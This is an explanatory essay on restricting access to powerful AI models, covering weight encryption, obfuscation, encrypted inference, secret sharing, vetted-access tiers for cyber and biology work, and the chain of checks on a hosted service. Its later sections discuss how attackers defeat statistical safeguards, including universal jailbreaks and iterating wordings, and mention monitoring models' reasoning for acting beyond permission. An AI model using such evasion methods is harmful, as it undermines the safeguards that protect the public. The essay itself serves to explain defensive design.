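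A thief who steals a locked copy of a model can keep it until he gets the key. If the key leaks in five years, he can unlock his copy, even if the developer has since changed the key on its own. The developer therefore has to keep the old key secret for as long as the old model would be dangerous.

A lock that only delays a thief is worthwhile on a weapon because the weapon may be recovered before the thief gets past the lock, but recovery works badly for files, which can be copied. Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. If there are ten copies, the chance of finding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred copies, it is about three in 100,000. Investigators also can't tell when they have found every copy, because nobody notices that an unknown copy is missing. Seizing computers can still reduce misuse, because running a large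 model takes expensive hardware, but it doesn't recover the weights.

### Can a developer scramble the program?

A developer could hand out a model and a credential check as a single scrambled program if nobody could separate the two. The program would take a prompt and a credential, and answer only if the credential was valid. Its holder could run it but could not extract the weights or remove the check. Cryptographers call this kind of scrambling obfuscation.

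In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether obfuscation is possible in general. They required an obfuscator to turn a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is a "virtual black box". This means that whatever someone can efficiently work out from holding O(P), they could also work out just by submitting inputs to P and seeing the outputs. For an AI model, this would make a copy on the user's own disc no more revealing than an account on a hosted service with no limit on requests.

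They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. A simplified version of the argument uses two secret random numbers, a and b, and two programs:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Someone who can only send inputs to C and D will almost never guess the input a, so C seems to output 0 every time, and they have no program that would make D output 1. Someone who has a scrambled version of C can give it to D, which outputs 1 because the scrambled version still behaves like C. The holder has therefore learned something the outsider could not. The full proof combines C and D into one program, and anyone holding a scrambled version of it can recover the entire source code, while an outsider learns practically nothing.

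The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing power, and even if the scrambled program only has to give the right output with high probability. Under widely believed assumptions, it also holds for a very simple class of circuits, so restricting obfuscation to simple programs is unlikely to avoid it.

Barak and colleagues proved only that some programs cannot be obfuscated, and they described their counterexamples as somewhat contrived. They left open whether an obfuscator could work for a restricted but useful set of programs or meet a weaker definition of obfuscation. An ordinary language model may or may not be one of the programs that cannot be obfuscated, so a developer who claims to have scrambled a model securely can't rely on a general theorem and needs an argument about that particular model.

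Even a perfect black box would give the developer less control than a hosted service. The holder could run it offline, where the program could not reliably check whether the developer had cancelled a credential. An authorised user could share the credential, and everyone who had it could send as many prompts as their computers could process.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers turned to one of the weaker definitions, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. For example, one might calculate (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. If one of them is obfuscated, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to tell which of the two had been obfuscated.

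For years, every known indistinguishability obfuscator relied on a new mathematical assumption made for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build one for general programs from four assumptions that researchers had studied for a long time. Two concern how hard it is to solve linear equations that contain errors, and a third concerns algebraic groups already used elsewhere in cryptography. The fourth is that a very simple kind of function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random. The obfuscator is secure if all four assumptions hold, as researchers believe they do.

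This was a major theoretical advance, but it isn't clear that it would protect a model's weights. In effect, the definition guarantees only that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of the same size with the same behaviour. If every such program reveals something useful about the weights, the obfuscated one may too. Cryptographers can sometimes prove stronger protection against a person with no valid credential, because for that person the program is practically the same as one that always refuses. But ordinary encryption already protects the weights from that person and adds very little overhead.

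The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Jain and colleagues proved that the obfuscator runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. That power may hardly matter for a small program, but it determines whether obfuscating a model with 8 billion weights is practical. If the work grew with the square of the number of weights, it would take 6.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, and a machine doing 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish in about 18 hours. If it grew with the cube, the same machine would need about 16 million years. These exponents are only illustrations, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of the computation needed to obfuscate a language model. The holder would also have to run the obfuscated program for every answer, which would take further computation after the one-off obfuscation step.

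### Why a program that runs once needs hardware

A developer might settle for limiting how many times a user can run the model. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes a program that its holder can run on one input of their choice before it "self destructs". The holder learns the result and nothing else about the program. The idea extends to programs that can run k times.

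Software alone can't limit a program to one use, because the holder can copy the program before running it, then use the original on one input and the copy on another. Encryption doesn't solve the problem, since the copy contains everything the original needs to run. Copying is also why software alone can't limit the number of password guesses.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore added a simple hardware device that holds two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The user gives it a single bit, and it outputs the matching key and destroys itself. The developer encrypts the program so that running it requires one key per input bit, and supplies one device for each bit.

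For a three-bit input, the developer supplies three devices, each containing one key for 0 and one for 1. A user who chooses 101 receives the key for 1 from the first device, the key for 0 from the second and the key for 1 from the third, which let him run the program on 101. Running it on 100 would require the third device's key for 0, which no longer exists. Copying the encrypted program doesn't help, because every copy needs the same missing key.

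In principle, the scheme needs little hardware, because the devices store keys and do none of the program's calculations. But a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would use up 8,000 devices for a single answer. A post of the same title on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, *One-Time Programs* (2022), gives a more basic reason that nobody uses these programs. Nobody makes the hardware, although it would be much simpler than a typical smartcard. The post describes an attempt to build one-time programs from hardware that already exists in phones and cloud services. Any such design also depends on hardware, rather than software, to keep the chip's secrets from anyone who opens it.

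### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A user encrypts a prompt and sends it to the provider, whose machines run the model on the encrypted prompt and return an answer that only the user can decrypt.

The method is slow because each operation adds some noise to the encrypted data, and the machine has to run a slow refreshing step before the noise grows too large. A language model needs many operations in sequence, so it needs this step repeatedly. Recent measurements use Llama-3-8B, Meta's fairly small model with 8 billion weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) in just over six minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. An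 older system took about 27 minutes on the same task and hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of about a minute and a half for a prompt of that length, also on one H100.

Those figures cover reading the prompt. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds for each token. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take about five and a half hours. Without encryption, the same model on similar hardware would write it in a few seconds.

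| Work | Task with Llama-3-8B | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | read a 128-token prompt | one H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | read a 128-token prompt | one H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | read a 128-token prompt | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | read a 128-token prompt | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Yu and colleagues | write one token | GPU | under 100 s |

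The teams used different algorithms and settings, so the differences between rows don't measure progress exactly. Speed also rises more slowly than the number of chips. With eight H100s, You and colleagues got less than four times the speed of one, partly because some steps have to wait for others and partly because the chips spend time exchanging data. Still, encrypted inference on a small model now takes minutes or hours, which may be acceptable for an occasional sensitive question, though not for ordinary use of a large model.

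In these systems the encryption hides the user's prompt from the provider but does not protect the model from theft. Yu and colleagues assume a server that holds the weights unencrypted, so a thief who breaks into it can steal a working copy. The weights are hidden from the user only because they stay on the provider's machine, as with any hosted service.

Encrypted prompts may even make use control harder, because the provider can't read what the user is asking for. The provider could run a safeguard classifier on the encrypted prompt and use the encrypted result to blank out a prohibited answer, without learning the result. But this would add to an already large amount of computation, and the provider would have no readable record of misuse to justify closing an account.

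Developers can also reverse the arrangement and encrypt the model. In *PrivDNN* (2026), the user runs a neural network on their own machine, but the network's owner has encrypted some of its parameters. Only the owner can decrypt anything calculated from them, so the user can't read the result without the owner's help. This is the closest software equivalent of a permissive action link, because the owner can refuse to decrypt.

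The security argument holds only for "honest-but-curious" users, who follow the agreed procedure exactly while trying to learn what they can from it. It also assumes that the user doesn't have the owner's training data, with which they could train a similar model. A thief has no reason to follow the procedure, so the guarantee doesn't cover thieves. Encrypting every weight of a large language model in this way would probably take even more computation than encrypting the prompts, since multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one. Since the owner has to take part in every use, many developers would find it simpler to host the model themselves.

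### Dividing the key among several people

If encryption protects the weights, somebody has to hold the key, and a single holder could misuse or lose it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret, such as a key, among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it but any k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

The method uses the fact that k points determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1. For example, two points determine a straight line, so a line works when any two of three people should be able to act.

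Take a secret key of 7, and do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the value at x = 0. The three holders receive the values at 1, 2 and 3:

- Anna: q(1) = 10
- Ben: q(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- Carla: q(3) = 16, which becomes 5

Suppose Ben and Carla meet. The value rises from 2 at x = 2 to 5 at x = 3, so the slope is 3. They go back two steps from Ben's value to get 2 − 6 = −4, then add 11 to get the key, 7. Anna and Ben could also find the key. The value changes by −8 from Anna's 10 to Ben's 2, and adding 11 gives the same slope of 3. One step back from 10 is 7.

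From her own share, Anna knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and whoever set up the scheme chose the slope at random, so she learns nothing about the secret from her share. More computing power would not help her. A real key needs a far larger modulus, because anyone could guess among 11 values, but the procedure is the same.

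Shamir noted that the choice of k and n can give a large enough group the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block. This is the conflict between "always" and "never" in another form. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being unreachable and, separately, a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others:

| Holders needed | Chance that the key is unavailable | Chance that corrupt holders can rebuild it |
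|---|---|---|
| any one of three | 1 in a million | about 3% |
| any two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |
| all three | about 3% | 1 in a million |

Requiring two of three holders is a reasonable compromise here, and better on both counts than a single holder at 1% each. The figures make it look better than it is, because real holders are not independent. Three employees of one company may obey the same manager, and one power cut may make all three unreachable.

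Splitting a decryption key among several holders protects it only until they combine their shares to rebuild it. The whole key is then on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy both the key and the decrypted weights. Once someone has copied the weights, it makes no difference how carefully the holders guard their shares. Deleting the key afterwards protects only against people who haven't already copied it. The whole key was also in one place when it was first split, so someone could have copied it then too.

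One response is to rebuild the key only inside protected hardware, such as a trusted execution environment. Another is to have several parties compute together on their shares of the key without ever rebuilding it. Yu and colleagues point out that such methods need either a great deal of communication or a third party that doesn't collude with the others, and that they also put a considerable load on the user's machine.

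### Guarantees, assumptions and failures

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference monitor on a hosted service | users do only what the access list allows | the provider keeps custody, and the monitor meets Anderson's three conditions | someone takes over the server, or a program skips the check |
| Encrypted copy | the weights are useless without the key | a long random key that stays secret | the key leaks, or an authorised user keeps the decrypted weights |
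| Password check in software that the user holds | nothing against a determined holder | the holder leaves the check in place | the holder removes it |
| Black-box obfuscation | a copy reveals no more than its answers do | the program belongs to a class that someone can obfuscate | no method works for all programs |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | nobody can tell apart two programs with the same size and behaviour | four hard mathematical problems | it may not hide the weights, and the cost may be prohibitive |
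| One-time program | one run on one input | a device that really destroys the unused key | someone reads both keys from the device |
| Encrypted prompts | the provider can't read the prompt or the answer | secure encryption and a server that follows the procedure | it leaves the weights unencrypted on the server |
| Encrypted parameters | the user needs the owner to decrypt results | users who follow the procedure | a dishonest user departs from it |
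| Secret sharing, two of three | one holder alone learns nothing about the key | no two holders collude | someone copies the key or the weights after two holders rebuild the key |

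## Deciding who is authorised, and for what

A reference monitor checks each request against a list of what the user may do. An AI company has to write that list for thousands of customers whom its staff have never met, and who may want the same capability for opposite reasons.

A complete entry might allow five named engineers at a hospital software company to use a restricted model until 31 March to find flaws in the company's own programs and demonstrate them on a test server. It would also let either the company or the model's developer end the permission sooner. Before agreeing to this, the developer has to decide what evidence the engineers must show.

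### What a permission has to specify

The first step is to define the capability, because the other choices depend on how dangerous it is. "Cybersecurity" is too broad. It covers repairing a known bug, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allows without special permission. It also covers testing an attack on a power grid, which Anthropic reserves for a few specialist teams. A narrow definition also limits the damage from a mistaken approval. For example, members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program get looser safeguards on cybersecurity, but the safeguards on biology stay in place.

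Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that a developer write a policy on which uses qualify for access, then ask each applicant to state their intended use. Many universities already require researchers to submit a plan for review before they start work that others could misuse. The paper also proposes checking each applicant's identity and trustworthiness, and limiting fine-tuning so that users can't add a dangerous capability without oversight.

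A rule about what people may use a model for can preserve abilities that a technical restriction would remove. In *Structured access*, Shevlane considered a developer who doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could leave medical text out of the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. With vetting, the approved users would still have a model that knows some medicine.

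Developers should ask for evidence that matches what they need to know about an applicant. A passport shows who she is, and a professional certificate shows that she can do the work, but a skilled criminal could have both. Permission from a system's owner comes closer to proving a legitimate purpose. Anthropic therefore asks companies' red teams, who test their employer's systems by attacking them, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Their confirmation is still the applicant's own statement, and no document can show what an applicant will do later.

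A permission with no end date gradually becomes out of date as people change jobs and projects finish. Anthropic's guide to the programme gives no fixed term for a grant, but the company limits how long some credentials last. Members in the lowest tier have to replace their API keys, the passwords that let a program use the service, at least every seven days. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can therefore use it for three and a half days on average. Anthropic plans to stop accepting long-lived keys from this tier on 15 December 2026. Replacing keys limits how long a stolen one works, but it doesn't make anyone check whether the legitimate user still needs the permission.

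Several parties may be able to revoke someone's access. A customer's administrator can remove an employee, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A government can overrule both. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. The United States government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both, so even vetted defenders lost access. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 and, after the government approved, restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

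### Person, organisation, project or request

Granting access to one person makes an identifiable individual responsible for every use. But a person does many things, and anyone who steals her login gets all her permissions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore began requiring individual accounts in its cyber defence programme to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, on 1 September 2026. Anthropic also admits individuals, but only to its lowest tier.

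Authorising an organisation takes less work, because the provider checks one company and the company chooses the staff. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* requires an approved organisation to assign its grant to a particular group of people before anyone can use it. The provider then relies on the customer's administrator, so the number of users matters. If each user independently has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 22% with 25 users and 53% with 75, Anthropic's limits for its two higher tiers. An organisation on Anthropic's developer platform that exceeds its limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, so adding one user too many could interrupt a whole team's work.

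Authorisation can be narrower and cover a single project. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service or product that a member offers to customers. In an approved managed service, the member's staff use the model and review the results, and the customer never prompts it. Narrow projects make misuse easier to notice, since a question about a bank's payment system looks out of place in work on hospital software. But a defender in an emergency may need to examine a system that no approved project covers, and Anthropic aims to decide applications for approval in about a week.

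Checking each request is the most precise method, because it can catch an approved user doing something she isn't authorised to do. It is also the hardest to do well. Staff can't read every request before the model answers, and software that sees only the text has to rely on what the user says about herself.

### Matching verified users to types of content

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025), a researcher at ETH Zurich, combined a lasting check on the user with a check on each answer. He gave the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Refusing everyone fails the researcher, but answering everyone helps the attacker, who may be able to assemble a harmful result from answers that each look ordinary.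 Asking users to explain themselves in the chat doesn't solve this, because anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher.

In his framework, the provider and outside experts divide sensitive knowledge into content categories and decide what verification each requires. In biology, basic facts might be open to everyone, gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. As the model answers, a classifier identifies the category, and the system checks whether the user has the right credential. A user without it gets a refusal that names the missing verification. If the classifier is unsure, the system can generate the answer but log and review it before the user sees it.

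Wybitul argues that where a service already refuses everyone, adding verification can only help. Honest users gain a way to get an answer, and safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. The argument depends heavily on the check being that strict. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 applicants are honest and 10 are malicious, and that the check admits 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the malicious ones. It admits 891 honest people and one malicious one. The 99 honest people it rejects are no worse off than before. Malicious people make up about 0.1% of those admitted, compared with 1% of applicants, but the old policy would have refused that one malicious person too. Whether helping 891 honest users justifies admitting one attacker depends on how much damage the attacker can do.

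Where a service currently answers everyone, adding verification makes work harder for honest users. To estimate the burden, Wybitul imagined a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect about 0.85% of all queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refused. But his figure is an average over all users of a general service, and a virologist might face the check on most questions about her work. Identity services charge less than $2 per user, so for the middle category the inconvenience matters more than the price.

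Nobody had tested the complete framework when Wybitul proposed it, and the hardest part is probably identifying the category. A provider could train a separate model for each level of access, which would be robust because the public model would lack the restricted knowledge, but it might have to maintain dozens of models. Wybitul also suggested storing each field's knowledge in a removable module, though this was entirely theoretical. Classifiers are more practical, but one much weaker than the model it screens may miss things. Some harmful knowledge may also be essential for harmless work, in which case no set of categories can separate the two.

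### One question from two users

Suppose two people submit the source code of a program that hospitals use to book appointments. Both ask whether it has a flaw that would let an outsider read patients' records, and for an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. One has an ordinary account and has proved nothing about himself. The other works on security for the company that makes the program, and Anthropic has approved her employer for Defense Access, the lowest tier of its programme.

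The first person uses Fable 5.1, a public model from September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model may help anyone find vulnerabilities, but its safeguards pass requests for exploits to a less capable model. He can probably learn about the flaw and how to repair it, but Fable 5.1 won't write the exploit. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, because a programmer can often repair a flaw without an exploit. However, a skilled attacker who knows where the flaw is might still write the exploit himself.

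The defender uses Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Defense Access covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, so she should get help demonstrating it on a test copy. If she wants to develop a full exploit for a simulated attack, her employer needs the next tier. Her request therefore involves separate permissions for finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw.

If she later asks the same question about a rival company's program, her credential is still valid and the content category is the same, so a check of only these two would let her continue. But she would need the rival's authorisation, or to be doing independent research within the programme's rules. Source code doesn't reliably show who owns it or whether the owner has agreed to a test. To enforce the authorised purpose, a provider therefore needs a list of the systems each customer may test, or monitoring that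 detects when a customer goes beyond that purpose.

### OpenAI's tiers and the restrictions on Astra

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it then added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a guide current in June, the company considered an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity community. Members could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. They could not resell their access or build it into a product, and buying a contract did not guarantee approval.

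OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced two new access tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for advanced security work. Individuals and organisations can apply for either. OpenAI checks their identity and account security, requires legal declarations about how they will use the models, and monitors that use.

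The company tested how often its models would answer advanced requests, such as developing a series of exploits or getting round a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the separate screening system, and the model's own training still leads it to refuse. OpenAI had to train another model before approved users could get the help. Authorising users therefore requires a model that will answer their requests, as well as a list of who is approved. The test covered the most sensitive work, whereas OpenAI recommends Blue for everyday defence. It also measured whether the model answered rather than whether the answer was right.

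OpenAI separated general access to GPT-6 Astra from access to its cyber capabilities. It judged that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so some users have less access than the public default.

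An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. In the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but that they should greatly reduce the risk when combined with its other protections.

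### Anthropic's programmes for cybersecurity and biology

At first, Anthropic itself chose which organisations to authorise. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which let its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use a model called Mythos Preview for defensive work. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The company looked for organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

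In October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications, from one level of access to three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | individuals and organisations | organisations | organisations |
| Work it covers | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
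| Main checks | identity, description of the work, account security | also proof of professional standing and background checks on staff | also an in-depth review with the US government |
| User limit | none by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Applicants for Anthropic's middle tier can qualify in several ways. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm can provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client.

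By November, Anthropic offered a newer model through the same programme (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The company keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. It has announced how many organisations joined Glasswing, but its guide to the newer programme sets limits per customer without giving a total. OpenAI's announcement of the Daybreak tiers does not give the number of members either.

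For biology, Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September 2026 and later opened applications to researchers. The public model sends questions about life science research to a less capable model, while approved scientists can put them to Mythos. Good and bad uses are hard to separate by content. In one of Anthropic's tests, its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, and the same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Keeping the two programmes separate means that an impostor who gets into one doesn't automatically gain the other's capabilities.

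### The provider's own staff

A developer's employees can often use a model before anyone outside the company, and perhaps without the safeguards that apply to customers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies developing them, and that there appeared to be no rules for their use there. In Stevens's terms, these employees are insiders for whom the first factor is already 1.

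Some employees of an AI company need unrestricted access to its models. A safety tester can't find out how dangerous a model is if safeguards stop it from answering, but a colleague who wants help writing a report doesn't need a version without safeguards. Stix and colleagues proposed levels of internal access based on what each person's job requires and potentially on security clearance. They also proposed an oversight board and a dedicated team to supervise internal use. Their account of privileged access covers AI systems as well as people, so an agent that runs experiments for the company needs its own authorisation.

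For Astra and similar models, OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted their saved copies and monitored everything the models did, including their written reasoning. It also required each model to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before employees could use it. Encryption mainly protects against theft, while the evaluation mainly guards against a model that acts beyond its permission. Monitoring could also reveal an employee's misuse, but only if the company has already decided what each employee may do.

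An employee who reviews applications could take a bribe and admit a criminal to a trusted access programme without having access to the model's weights. Requiring two reviewers for the higher tiers would reduce this risk, much as the two-person rule does for weapons, provided that applicants can't choose their reviewers.

### The dispute over who should decide

Many people object to private companies choosing who may defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, because a security firm's competitive position now depends partly on which models it can use. The AI companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and Anthropic sells a product that scans software for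 flaws. Either company might one day have to decide whether to give a competitor access.

The companies can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access as long as a general release would also give attackers the capability, and that whoever runs a hosted service has to enforce the choice anyway. Published criteria and outside certificates make their decisions less arbitrary, and in this respect Anthropic's tiers improve on Glasswing's hand-picked membership. But Anthropic still decides, and the remedy it offers rejected applicants is to reapply after seven days. An independent appeal would answer more of the objection. Giving the choice to a government would make it more accountable to that country's voters, but that government could then cut off defenders elsewhere completely, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows.

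Small and foreign defenders have the most reason to complain. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations could use it, and a criterion based on harm to 100 million people favours large suppliers. Checks can also fail for no clear reason. In a forum post called *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had approved him at once, while OpenAI's system rejected him even though its identity check had succeeded. Support staff told him they could not escalate the case. This single account doesn't show how common the problem is.

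Anthropic admits individuals to its lowest tier and says it is working with the US government to include more foreign partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone may use. Small organisations also benefit when a large supplier repairs a program they use, but this doesn't help with programs they wrote themselves. Wybitul suggested temporary manual approval for researchers whose countries don't issue the required certificate. That would help them, but it would restore some of the discretion that certificates were meant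 to remove.

Identity checks also threaten privacy. They connect a real name to questions that may reveal a company's weaknesses or a scientist's unpublished work, and a thief who stole the records would learn who had asked what. Anthropic says it logs every time a person views the retained data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases and doesn't train models on it. It has also developed a system in which large customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review, while automated monitoring continues. This protects an honest company's secrets much better, but it is less reassuring if the company itself is misusing the model, because its own staff would be reviewing the evidence.

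The most far-reaching objection is to the power of developers, who decide what everyone else may use and may keep the strongest systems for their own work. Stix and colleagues feared that a company could accumulate power in this way without outsiders noticing, and recommended that companies share information about their internal systems with selected government agencies. This would make secret use harder, but would also give those agencies knowledge that the public lacks.

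Competition may weaken this power, but it would weaken the protection too. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had only about 200 organisations. The first 50 or so members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slow part. A year-long restriction helps defenders only to the extent that they finish the repairs in that time.

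## Enforcing the decision on a hosted service

A permission takes effect only when the provider's machines apply it to each request. When the approved security engineer at the hospital software company asks a restricted model whether a suspected flaw in the booking program is real, her request has to pass several checks before she sees an answer, and more checks follow afterwards.

### One request from login to review

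The engineer first logs in with a credential, such as a hardware security key, and the service verifies it. The service then looks up which model her account may use, with which safeguards, and until what date. These two steps serve as Anderson's reference monitor. A short program can carry them out and give the same answer every time.

The lookup can only use facts that the provider has on record. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them. If users' nationalities had been on record, the service could have checked them and blocked only foreign nationals.

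Next, a safeguard classifier scores how likely it is that the engineer is asking for prohibited help. If the score is above a threshold, the service blocks the request or passes it to a weaker model. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which may still decline it, because developers train models to refuse some requests. As the model writes its answer, a classifier scores the text so far and can stop the answer midway.

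The service also records the exchange. Automated systems search the records for patterns that no single request would show, and staff may review the results. A provider can do screening or record-keeping without the other. For now, Anthropic lets some business customers opt out of data retention, but its real-time classifiers still check all their traffic.

If reviewers find misuse, the provider can revoke the permission, and the service will refuse the account's next request. Complete revocation must also stop tasks already running and cancel every key issued under the account.

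| Step | Question | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Is this credential valid? | exact |
| Permission lookup | Does this account's permission cover this model today? | exact |
| Input screening | Does this request seek prohibited help? | statistical |
| Trained refusal | Should the model decline? | statistical |
| Output screening | Is this answer becoming harmful? | statistical |
| Review | Do the records show misuse? | statistical, then human judgement |
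| Revocation | Has the provider cancelled this permission? | exact |

### Why screening gives no guarantee like a PAL's

An exact check can still let in the wrong person, such as someone with a stolen credential, but clever wording can't change its result. Before the weapon leaves the factory, the designer of a PAL can therefore calculate a thief's chance of guessing the code.

Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a classifier. If one misses 5% of the prohibited requests in a test, that figure is an average over the requests the testers chose. Someone who tried 20 requests, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can do better by learning from each failure, and can reuse and share any wording that works. The developer can measure how hard it is to find such a wording, but can't prove that none exists.

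### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard a model, one for requests and one for answers. The team at Anthropic built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards on most questions in a field, such as chemical weapons.

Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, he gets all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But a technique that works on one question will probably work on similar ones, so the true chance is likely to be higher.

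The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote sample requests and answers for each topic. The team added translated, paraphrased and disguised versions and trained the classifiers on all the samples. To change the policy, developers edit the list, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers. After each token of an answer, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful.

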